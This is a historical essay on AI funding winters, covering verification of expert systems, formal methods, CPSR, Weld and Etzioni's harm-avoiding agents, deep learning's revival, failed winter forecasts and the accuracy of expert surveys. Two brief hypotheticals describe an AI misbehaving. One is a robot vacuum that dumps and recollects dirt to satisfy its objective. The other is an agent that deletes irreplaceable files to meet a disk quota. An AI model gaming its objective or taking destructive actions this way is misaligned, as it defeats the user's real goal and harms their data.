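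A check like this can find gaps and contradictions but cannot show whether a rule is true. To learn that, researchers had to test the program on real cases. In a trial published in 1979, eight specialists judged treatments for ten meningitis patients without knowing which ones MYCIN had chosen. They rated 65 per cent of MYCIN's choices acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for five members of Stanford's medical faculty. These results suggest that bad advice was not the reason medical expert systems disappeared.

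Research on checking expert systems' rules grew as the market for these systems was failing. Organisations that already owned them still needed to know whether they worked. Lockheed published a checker in 1987, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a workshop on the subject in 1988, and a European conference series began in 1991. NASA also sponsored this work because it was considering expert systems for spaceflight. But the checkers worked on if-then rules, so they could not be used on neural networks. Later tests of medical AI compare programs with doctors under blind conditions, as MYCIN's evaluation did, but the testers could have taken that method from drug trials instead.

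### Proving that software is correct

Formal verification uses logic to prove that a program or design meets its specification in every case the specification allows, not just the cases that someone tests. In the 1980s, much of the American funding for this work came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which wanted computers that could store secrets without leaking them to users with a lower clearance.

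In 1983, the NSA's computer security centre published a rating scheme known as the Orange Book. To earn the highest rating, A1, a manufacturer had to specify its design in formal logic and show that the design obeyed the security policy. This gave companies a reason to pay for verification regardless of AI's popularity.

In 1990 Digital Equipment Corporation, the owner of XCON, cancelled a secure operating system that it had designed for the A1 rating. Too few customers wanted it, and export controls limited foreign sales.

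Chip makers became important users of theorem provers a few years later. In 1994 a mathematician found that Intel's Pentium processor made errors in division, and replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million. Its competitor AMD then used a theorem prover called ACL2 to check the division method of a new processor. ACL2 descended from a program that Robert Boyer and J Moore had begun at Edinburgh in the early 1970s, when Lighthill was writing his report on British AI.

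Another theorem prover, LCF, began at Stanford's AI laboratory in 1972. Researchers developed its methods further in Britain, and in 2009 a team used one of its descendants, Isabelle, to verify seL4, the core of a secure operating system. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), a safety agenda, cites seL4 as a foundation for building safer AI. Of the four kinds of work, formal verification has the clearest record of later reuse.

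Russell and colleagues describe limits to the usefulness of formal verification for AI. A proof about an AI system shows that if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, the system's behaviour satisfies certain requirements. The assumptions may be false in the real world, and the requirements may be badly chosen. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible could empty its container onto the floor and collect the same dirt again. A proof that it obeyed its instructions would be correct even though the floor was still dirty. Systems that learn are even harder to verify because their behaviour changes after the designer has finished.

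### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

The fourth group tried to influence what governments built. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) began in 1981, when researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto started discussing nuclear war by email, and became a formal organisation in 1983. It relied on membership fees and donations, including foundation grants.

In 1984 Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman published CPSR's criticism of DARPA's Strategic Computing plan. The plan had suggested that a defence against nuclear missiles might have to rely almost completely on automated systems, because people would react too slowly. The critics replied that computer systems are least reliable in situations their designers did not foresee, which are common in war, and that greater speed would leave people less time to notice a mistake.

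CPSR did not stop the programme, and DARPA's later cuts had other causes. The end of the Cold War made CPSR's original subject less urgent, and the group gave more attention to privacy and government surveillance. In 1994 it helped set up the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which continued after CPSR dissolved in 2013.

CPSR's money came from outside AI, so the funding collapse did not threaten it directly. But CPSR did lose a target of its campaigning, and an organisation that campaigns against a particular programme needs a new subject when that programme ends, even if it still has supporters.

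### The call for agents that avoid harm

Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington came closer than any of these groups to the modern idea of AI safety. In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), subtitled "a call to arms", they asked how to stop a software agent from doing damage while carrying out an order. The title comes from the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose first law forbids robots to harm people.

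"The First Law of Robotics" (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to reduce disk usage to below 90 per cent of capacity. The agent does so by deleting irreplaceable files, which the user had assumed it would leave alone.

Weld and Etzioni proposed a type of instruction called "dont-disturb". If a condition C holds before the agent starts, it must still hold after every action:

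if C is true in the initial state W₀, then C is true in every later state Wⱼ.

For the disk, C could be "this item is on a backup tape or still on the disk". Suppose the agent considers deleting paper.tex, which has no backup. Before adding the deletion to its plan, it works out that deleting the file would make C false. It can then add a step to copy the file to tape first. If that is impossible, it must drop the deletion and look for another way to free up space. If there is none, it refuses the order.

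The rule applies only to damage that the agent itself would cause, so the agent does not have to recover a file that is already missing. Because of this limit, these instructions can never contradict each other, since an agent can always obey all of them by doing nothing.

Under a weaker instruction, "restore", the agent was to tidy up when it had finished, for example by compressing files it had opened. The user's order ranked above "restore" and below "dont-disturb".

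The method worked only if the agent knew everything relevant about its surroundings, nothing else could change them, and every action had a predictable result. These assumptions are reasonable for a small file system but not for a busy street. Someone also had to list what the agent must not disturb, so the method offered no protection against harms nobody had thought of. Weld and Etzioni presented it as an illustration and did not claim it was the right way to build agents.

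The Office of Naval Research, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the researchers' own university funded the paper on harm. The NSF grant numbers indicate awards made between 1989 and 1993, so some AI researchers were winning new grants while DARPA was cutting funding for expert systems. The grants were for general research, and the paper was one product of a larger effort to build software agents.

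David Pynadath and Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California published a direct response to Weld and Etzioni in 2001, *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*. They had built software assistants that arranged meetings for their colleagues, and proposed letting users forbid particular actions or outcomes. Later, in a research agenda linked to an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures, Russell and colleagues quoted Weld and Etzioni's warning that society would reject unsafe agents. Russell's group used the quotation to argue for research on reliable AI in general, and did not develop the "dont-disturb" method. Two responses in about twenty years do not amount to a research programme, though there may have been others.

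### Why some of the work lasted

The outcomes may have differed because some research had a funder outside AI, used methods that did not depend on one technique, or was required by regulations.

| Work | Funder outside AI | Usable beyond expert systems | Required by regulation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | At first | Ideas yes, most programs no | No | About twenty quiet years, then a new programme |
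| Checking rules | Partly, through aerospace | Mostly no | Not generally | Grew until the early 1990s, then lost most of its subject |
| Formal verification | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the highest security rating | Moved into chips and secure software |
| CPSR | Yes | Yes | No | Changed subject and lasted until 2013 |

Funding from outside AI helped explanation research but was not enough to sustain it. Civilian agencies increased their spending on basic AI research from $12 million in 1984 to $35 million in 1988, according to the National Research Council. Explanation researchers with medical projects could in principle have returned to the National Institutes of Health, which had supported XPLAIN. Their publications still became scarce, and outside money could not make their programs work on neural networks.

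The evidence that regulation protects research is weaker. Medicine is heavily regulated, but no general rule required diagnostic programs to explain their conclusions, so working in medicine did not protect explanation research. The A1 rating did require formal methods, but Digital still cancelled its product. Regulation may have done more to revive explanation research. Mueller and colleagues cite European rules on automated decisions as one reason for the renewed interest, although lawyers disagree about how much of a right to an explanation those rules create.

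Of the three advantages, independence from a single technique fits the four cases best. Theorem provers were useful for operating systems and processors, and CPSR could apply its members' expertise to privacy. But formal verification had all three advantages, so its success cannot show which one mattered most. Four cases are also too few to settle the question, and they were chosen partly because people still remember them.

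The comparison helps distinguish a loss of funding from technical obsolescence. Digital's secure operating system lost its funding although its methods still worked, and other companies could use similar methods when they had a reason to pay for them. More money would have kept the Explainable Expert Systems team together longer, and its members might have started on neural networks sooner, but their existing software still could not have explained a neural network.

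## AI research from 1990 to 2023, and the winters that did not come

DARPA's basic research budget for information sciences, which funded machine learning, reasoning and speech, fell by 37 per cent between 1991 and 1996, or roughly 45 per cent after inflation. Investors had stopped backing AI start-ups. Software groups in large companies no longer gained anything by calling their work AI, but much of that work continued under other names.

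Combined attendance at AI conferences fell from its peak in 1986 until about 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s, according to Thomas Haigh's *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024). In an earlier column for the same magazine, Haigh calls the period "a two-decade slump", far longer than the usual dates for the winter, 1987 to 1993. But he found no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left the field in large numbers. The slump probably did more harm to people starting out, because grants became harder to get and there were fewer openings for doctoral students and junior researchers.

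### Research under other names

Expert systems, which were built from if-then rules, were easy to rename. During the 1990s, software companies sold the same kind of rules as "business logic", and network security products used them too. Companies that searched their sales records for patterns called it data mining.

IBM never called its speech research AI, although DARPA classed its own speech programme that way. The company began the work in the 1970s to find new uses for its mainframes. Fred Jelinek, who directed the group, gave up on writing rules of grammar and had a program learn from text how often one word follows another. If a sound could be "there" or "their" and the previous word was "over", the program would choose "there", because "over there" is much more common. The method needed a lot of text, and IBM's richest source was 100 million words of legal documents that it had transcribed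 while defending itself in an antitrust case. By 1984 its system could reliably handle a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe had to run overnight to process each sentence.

James and Janet Baker, who had developed a similar method at Carnegie Mellon, left IBM in 1979 because they thought it was too slow to sell simpler products. Their company, Dragon Systems, supported itself in its early years with custom projects, government contracts and programs that recognised one word at a time, according to the National Research Council. DARPA gave it the first of several contracts in 1986. Late in 1993 the Bakers realised that desktop computers would soon be fast enough to recognise continuous speech. They released a dictation program with a 23,000-word vocabulary in July 1997, and by the end of the year Dragon and IBM had together sold more than 75,000 copies of such software.

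Other researchers brought probability into reasoning. In 1988 Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, published a book on Bayesian networks, which link beliefs by probabilities and update them as evidence arrives. Microsoft used these networks in a project that began in 1993 and led to the assistant in Office 97, which estimated when a user needed help. Some of the project's researchers had earlier worked on NASA-sponsored displays for pilots and flight engineers.

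Researchers' ambitions shrank as well. Rodney Brooks, a robot builder who later ran MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1991 that "nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more". By the early 2000s, the company he founded with his students had sold millions of robotic vacuum cleaners.

### The return of neural networks

Neural network research lost most of its American funding after 1969, when nobody had a good way to train the networks' inner layers. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams demonstrated such a method, backpropagation, in *Nature*. It compares a network's answer with the correct one, works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each connection contributed to the error, and adjusts every connection slightly to reduce that error. Galanos notes in *To Have Done with The Metaphor of Summers and Winters* that the 1986 paper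 never uses the term "AI".

Hinton had finished a doctorate in AI at Edinburgh in the aftermath of the Lighthill report and could not find a job at first. He later worked at Carnegie Mellon but left for the University of Toronto, partly because he objected to the role of American computer scientists in President Reagan's missile defence plan. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research supported a small programme on neural computation that Hinton led from 2004. Other groups worked in Montreal, New York and Lugano, Switzerland.

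Some of the support came from organisations with a narrow problem to solve. The US Postal Service wanted machines to read ZIP codes, and supplied Bell Labs with handwritten digits to train a neural network. By 1996 commercial cheque-reading machines used the resulting network. DARPA had left neural networks out of its plan for Strategic Computing, but in 1988 it published a study whose leader expected them to be "the next major advance in computing technology". The conference now called NeurIPS began in 1987, the year most histories give for the start of the AI winter, so neural network research was growing as expert systems declined.

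Neural network research stayed small for a long time. The standard AI textbook of the 1990s gave it one chapter out of 27. Then in 2009 Hinton and two graduate students started a summer project at Microsoft and, within months, matched a speech transcription system that had taken the company more than a decade to build. In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a network, AlexNet, in a competition to label photographs. AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right label for only 15.3 per cent of the images, an error rate more than ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's. Another investment boom followed AlexNet's win.

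### Did the collapse delay AI?

There is a reasonable case that scarce funding delayed deep learning. Fewer grants meant fewer trained researchers for over a decade, and backpropagation had been around for 26 years when AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. The Microsoft project also suggests that neural networks could have overtaken older speech systems sooner if more people had tried them. A larger field might have been quicker to find some of the tricks that made deep networks trainable, such as better starting values for the connections.

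But the collapse of the late 1980s was not the main reason AI researchers neglected neural networks. The leading laboratories had rejected them long before, and Haigh found that the AI textbooks of the boom years did not discuss them. He argues that the loss of faith in the dominant methods made room for new ideas. If the boom had continued, much of the extra money would have gone to expert systems.

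Hardware is a stronger reason to doubt that the delay was long. AlexNet ran on graphics chips, which had improved mainly because people bought them to play video games. Its training pictures came from ImageNet, a database of more than 14 million images that researchers collected from the web and paid online workers to label. Neither the chips nor the web depended on AI budgets, so both kept improving through the winter.

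Grunewald (2023) estimates in *The prospect of an AI winter* that a chip performing a billion operations per second per dollar offers one million to ten million times as much computing power per dollar as the Lisp machines of the 1980s. Computing power that costs $1,000 at the later rate would have cost $1 billion to $10 billion on Lisp machines, far more than the entire 1988 federal AI budget of $274 million.

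More money could have shortened the wait. Grunewald cites estimates that the computing power a dollar buys from AI chips doubles every 1.5 to 3.1 years. If that also held in earlier decades, a tenfold improvement took about 3.3 doublings, or 5 to 10 years, so a laboratory with ten times the money could have run an experiment of AlexNet's size 5 to 10 years earlier. DARPA's cuts were much smaller. Reversing a cut of one third multiplies the budget by 1.5, which is equivalent to only one to two years of hardware progress.

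This estimate leaves out the loss of people, which is harder to measure and could have mattered more. It also applies only to a period when other customers were paying for better chips. AI companies are now among the largest buyers, so a funding collapse today could also slow hardware progress.

### Winters forecast between 2018 and 2023

The boom that followed AlexNet soon led to predictions of its end. In January 2018 the psychologist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, a paper on the limits of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. He wrote that the technique "may well be approaching a wall". In May the AI researcher Filip Piekniewski predicted a winter outright in *AI winter is well on its way*. He thought image recognition had stopped gaining much from extra computing power, self-driving cars were improving too slowly, and Google and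 Facebook were losing interest in research. Some of his evidence was thin, such as a fall in tweets by Andrew Ng, a prominent advocate of deep learning, from 0.8 a day in 2016 to less than 0.3 in 2018.

Piekniewski compared the coming winter to a stock market crash, almost certain to happen but impossible to date. That forecast is hard to score, but his claim about scale was easier to test. AlexNet had about 60 million parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly connection weights), and he doubted that a version a thousand times bigger would be qualitatively better. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, nearly 3,000 times as many as AlexNet, which could attempt tasks that nobody had specifically trained it to do. GPT-3 had a different design, so Piekniewski was right that researchers could not simply enlarge AlexNet, but he badly underestimated what more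 computing power would achieve.

Other warnings were weaker or relied on earlier ones. Popular Science cited Piekniewski in a 2018 article on the danger of a winter. Fournier-Viger (2018) warned in *Is the next artificial intelligence winter coming?* that investors might leave if AI did not meet their expectations. In December 2019, Mind Matters interpreted some sober remarks at the NeurIPS conference as an admission that "the end is near". In one of those remarks, the Google researcher Blaise Aguera y Arcas compared the field to a dog that had caught the car.

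The BBC's *Researchers* reported in January 2020 that some experts felt AI had reached a plateau. Several preferred the term "AI autumn", and Neil Lawrence of Cambridge thought the field was still in its "wonder years". *AI Winter Sets In*, an article from around 2019, also found little sign of a winter, because AI was earning revenue and depended less on government money than before. Venture investors had put $9.3 billion into AI start-ups in 2018, over 70 per cent more than in 2017.

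William Eden made the most detailed economic argument for a coming winter in a Twitter thread after ChatGPT's release. He argued that AI was too unreliable for the most valuable work and that the world's computing power would grow at most another hundredfold. He also argued that language models cost too much to run, since a ChatGPT query cost perhaps three to five times as much as a Google search. Grunewald replied in March 2023 that people judge reliability by the newest and hardest tasks, while older tasks keep getting more reliable. GPT-3 had correctly sorted lists of five digits in only 10 of 50 attempts, but two years later ChatGPT correctly sorted lists of ten in all five of Grunewald's trials. Grunewald defined a winter as a fall of at least half in annual global AI investment and put the chance of one by 2030 at 5 per cent.

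No AI winter had begun by December 2026. Only Piekniewski, Mind Matters and Eden had clearly predicted one. The other warnings concerned technical limits, a slowdown or a possible loss of investment. The warnings were also not independent of one another, since the BBC quoted Marcus and Popular Science relied partly on Piekniewski.

False alarms do not change how often funding collapses happen, but they affect how much weight a new warning deserves. One collapse in seventy years implies a chance of about 7 per cent in any five-year period. Suppose that warnings appear before every collapse and also in half of the five-year periods without one. Then

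chance of a collapse after a warning = 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.5 × 0.93) ≈ 13 per cent.

The figure of one half is a guess. If warnings appear in every period, hearing one should not change the forecast at all.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars gave the pessimists of 2018 their best evidence. In 2015 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, predicted a fully autonomous car on the road in 2018. General Motors was aiming for 2019 and Ford for 2021, according to Popular Science. All three dates passed without the promised cars. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and Piekniewski pointed to investigators' preliminary finding that its software had spent several seconds trying to classify what was in front of it.

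Several companies then cut back or ended their work on self-driving vehicles. The driverless truck start-up Starsky Robotics closed in 2020, and Uber sold its self-driving unit later that year. In October 2022 Ford and Volkswagen shut down Argo AI, which they had both backed. General Motors stopped funding robotaxi development at its subsidiary Cruise in December 2024.

Grunewald attributed the delays to the number of separate tasks involved in driving. If a trip requires 100 of them and a car does each one correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, it completes the trip without a mistake only about 90 per cent of the time. The rarest situations are also the hardest to handle, so a car can seem almost ready for years. Grunewald did not consider this a winter for self-driving cars, because companies in the field had raised more than $12 billion in 2021. But Argo closed the following year, so the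 2021 figure is too early to show whether investors stayed. Even if they left, the losses were limited to one use of AI and did not stop the wider boom.

Waymo survived because its owner, Alphabet, could cover years of losses with Google's advertising profits, which Starsky's investors could not do. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week by November 2026. An independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

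In late 2022, a forecaster could reasonably have called the driverless car industry a failure. Four years later, it was more accurate to say that the industry had arrived late and with fewer companies, and that it was still incomplete. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones, and the company paused its freeway rides across the country.

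## Expert surveys since 2005 and how accurate they were

Most forecasts from AI's early decades came from people who chose to publish them. Since 2005, researchers have asked groups of experts the same questions, with answers given as probabilities, and have sometimes repeated the questions years later. The newer surveys also cover dozens of narrow tasks. AI can now do many of these tasks, so researchers can measure the experts' errors on them, but they can't yet check the experts' dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

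### Collections of individual forecasts

Before the large surveys, evidence about AI predictions came mainly from lists of published statements. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions. More than a third placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts.

This pattern suggests that forecasters pick a date a comfortable number of years away, whenever they make the forecast. But a list of volunteered predictions could show the same pattern even if opinion in the field was changing, because people who expect a long wait have less reason to publish a date.

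Muehlhauser's collection also has only three HLMI predictions from 1971 to 1992, too few to show whether the expert-systems boom made researchers more optimistic or whether its collapse made them less so.

### The main surveys

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom reported the best-known early survey, from 2012 and 2013. They asked about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, an easier target than HLMI. Only 29 of the 170 respondents came from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). Another 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle a wide range of tasks. The AGI groups gave the earliest dates, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), so the result depended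 partly on whom they invited.

In 2016 AI Impacts surveyed a broader group. It contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). It repeated the survey in 2022. For the 2023 round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues added authors from four more conferences and journals and offered each respondent $50.

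All three rounds used the same definition of HLMI. Respondents had to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They also had to judge feasibility rather than adoption, and assume that science continued without major disruption.

Each respondent gave three points on a timeline, such as the years by which HLMI had a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance. Grace's team fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, averaged the curves, and reported the year t in which the average reached 50 per cent:

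(F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n = 0.5,

where Fᵢ(t) is the chance that respondent i gives to HLMI by year t. Suppose one person gives a 90 per cent chance by 2047 and another gives 10 per cent. Their joint forecast is 2047, although neither thinks 2047 is an even bet.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) instead surveys the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of 339 experts. Participants spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, compared with the 16 minutes Grace and her colleagues estimated for theirs. LEAP also includes 60 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

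| Survey | Respondents | Target | Year of even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170, from several groups | Most human professions | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 conference authors (21% of those contacted) | HLMI | 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | About 740 conference authors (17%) | HLMI | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 authors from six venues (15%) | HLMI | 2047 |
| LEAP, April–May 2026 | Expert panel | AGI for non-physical work | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

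*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey from 2019 that gave a date of 2060. It also reports new forecasts from some of the people who had answered in 2016. That group's forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small to rule out chance.

The biggest change came between 2022 and 2023, when the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier in 14 months. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out during that time. The wider range of respondents doesn't explain the change, because respondents who had published at the original two conferences gave answers very similar to those of the full sample.

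Researchers in industry responded at 61 per cent of the average rate and people with at least 1,000 citations at 69 per cent, so the survey probably under-represents the staff of leading AI companies. Grace and colleagues found no sign that this greatly affected the forecast dates. Only 7.6 per cent of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive.

The LEAP date needs some unpacking. For LEAP, AGI is a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median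 year was 2050, with a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore

0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent.

The overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5 per cent. This is halfway between 50 and 75 per cent, which suggests a date of about 2057, though multiplying medians from two questions is only approximate. So LEAP's experts in 2026 gave a later date for an easier target than AI Impacts' respondents gave for HLMI in 2023.

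A survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, drew a very different group. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that most of the 421 respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and that half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. The choice of survey can therefore change a timeline by decades, even before accounting for the respondents' accuracy.

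### How wording changes the answers

AI Impacts tested for a framing effect, a change in answers caused by how a question is worded. It asked some respondents about HLMI and others about "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives the year by which respondents as a group saw a 10 or 50 per cent chance of each.

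| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation, 10% | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Full automation, 50% | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every job. Full automation should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, or only slightly later. Respondents in 2023 put full automation 69 years after HLMI. The survey assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups of respondents probably don't explain the gap.

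The questions differed in other ways too. Before the one about full automation, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. This may have brought obstacles to mind. The full-automation question also didn't tell them to assume that science continued undisrupted, and some may have thought about when employers would adopt the machines. Grace's team don't know which explanation is right.

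Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Half of the respondents gave the years by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of arriving. The other half gave the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023, the first group put a 50 per cent chance 17 years away, and the second group put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 gives the two formats equal weight, because nobody knows which is more accurate.

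The 2016 survey also produced inconsistent answers about a much simpler task. Experts said AI would have an even chance of classifying images by 2020, but when asked for the chance that it could do so by 2026, they again said 50 per cent. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, suggests that many respondents had no settled opinion and made one up on the spot.

A change between survey rounds is still informative if the wording stays the same. In 2023, even the question format that produces later forecasts gave 34 years, less than the 37 years of the combined 2022 forecast. Researchers really had become more optimistic, although their answers do not establish a specific date.

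### The milestone scorecard

The 2016 and 2022 surveys also asked about 32 narrower tasks. Alexander worked out when AI first did each one, using outcomes up to 2023. The table shows a selection.

| Task | 2016 median | 2022 median | When AI did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Group images of unfamiliar objects | 2020–21 | 2025 | 2021 |
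| Write simple Python programs, such as a sorting program | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Sort lists much longer than any in training | 2021 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer easily searched factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026–27 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no agreed answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
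| Handle telephone banking as well as a person | 2022 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft players using only video of the screen | 2020 | 2025 | Not by 2023 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |

The 2016 forecasts were good. Alexander counts six tasks for which the experts' predicted dates were too early and six for which they were too late. His full list could put as many as eight tasks in the first group, depending on how one counts differences of a year or less, so the experts may have been slightly too optimistic. Only Angry Birds fell outside the range they were 90 per cent sure of.

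The 2022 forecasts look much worse. AI did nine of the tasks earlier than the experts expected, and they had given eight of those less than a 10 per cent chance of happening so soon. In three cases AI had already succeeded before the survey. For example, the experts forecast 2027 for poker, which AI had mastered in 2019. About three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT did five more tasks that the experts had expected to be four to ten years away.

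However, this comparison could only find tasks achieved earlier than predicted. The earliest median in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no task could have been late when the survey was scored in 2023. The nine early successes are real errors, but the absence of late ones is uninformative.

Alexander also tested "Platt's Law", a joke that forecasts always put transformative AI about 30 years away. If experts always predicted the same number of years ahead, their dates would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022, whereas keeping their original dates would have meant no shift. The median shift was three years, so the experts seem to have relied partly on habit. This did little harm in 2016 but failed badly when progress sped up.

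The experts were also poor at predicting which tasks AI would master first. In the 2022 survey, the correlation between the predicted and actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Some of the forecasts for the late tasks may not have been wrong. The survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year of deciding to try. Few laboratories have much reason to master Angry Birds, so the lack of a winning program is weak evidence that nobody could have built one.

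### Open problems in mathematics

The largest known errors were in forecasts about mathematics. In 2016, the median forecast for when AI would routinely prove theorems worth publishing in top journals was 2066, the latest date for any task on the survey's list. By 2023, the forecast was 2045, 22 years away.

The 2023 survey added a harder task, in which AI had to solve one problem from a list of long-standing unsolved problems without further human input. The survey's example was the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carried a $1 million prize. Respondents expected AI to be able to do this in 27 years, by 2050, later than any of the other 38 tasks.

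In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős proposed in 1946 (Quanta Magazine, *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, 2026). In July an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, according to Fortune (2026).

Then in October OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given to one model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372, or about 234, and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which they estimate very roughly cost $100 to $1,000.

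On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025.

The Riemann proof doesn't clearly meet the wording of the 2023 survey, because a person worked with the models. OpenAI's October results, in which a model received a list of open problems and solved more than 200 of them, fit it better. If those results count, a task that experts expected in 2050 happened in 2026. The survey's other mathematical task is harder to score, because it also required AI to come up with the theorems, and OpenAI had supplied the problems.

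LEAP's experts did better in 2025. They gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. But they disagreed widely, with a quarter giving at least 81 per cent and another quarter no more than 30 per cent, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

The event happened, and the experts had thought it more likely than not, at 60 per cent, but the timing was still a surprise. If they thought the chance was the same in every year from mid-2025 to the end of 2040, 60 per cent overall implies about 6 per cent a year, and only about 8 per cent by November 2026.

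Users of Metaculus, a website where people compete to make accurate predictions, were also cautious. In November 2025, their combined forecast on *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) was 38 per cent. In June 2026, after the unit distance result, the median forecast on *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (Metaculus, 2024) was still December 2035. Only 17 people had answered the second question, and its criteria were stricter, since the AI had to work independently and a journal had to publish the proof.

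Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a finished proof. About 42 per cent of OpenAI's results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language designed for such checks. There is no equally easy and certain test of a new legal strategy or a rewired house, so a 24-year error in forecasts about mathematics does not imply a similar error for other work.

### Forecasts for 2025

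The AI Digest survey is easier to score because it covered a single year. Respondents predicted results on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) and several effects on the wider world. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with what happened by the end of 2025.

| Question | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
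| Repairing real software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| Very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly close, although respondents underestimated progress in cybersecurity and overestimated it in software repair. Revenue was almost double the forecast, even though these respondents expected faster AI progress than almost anyone else. Part of that error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but even tripling the correct figure, about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, would have given only $19.2 billion.

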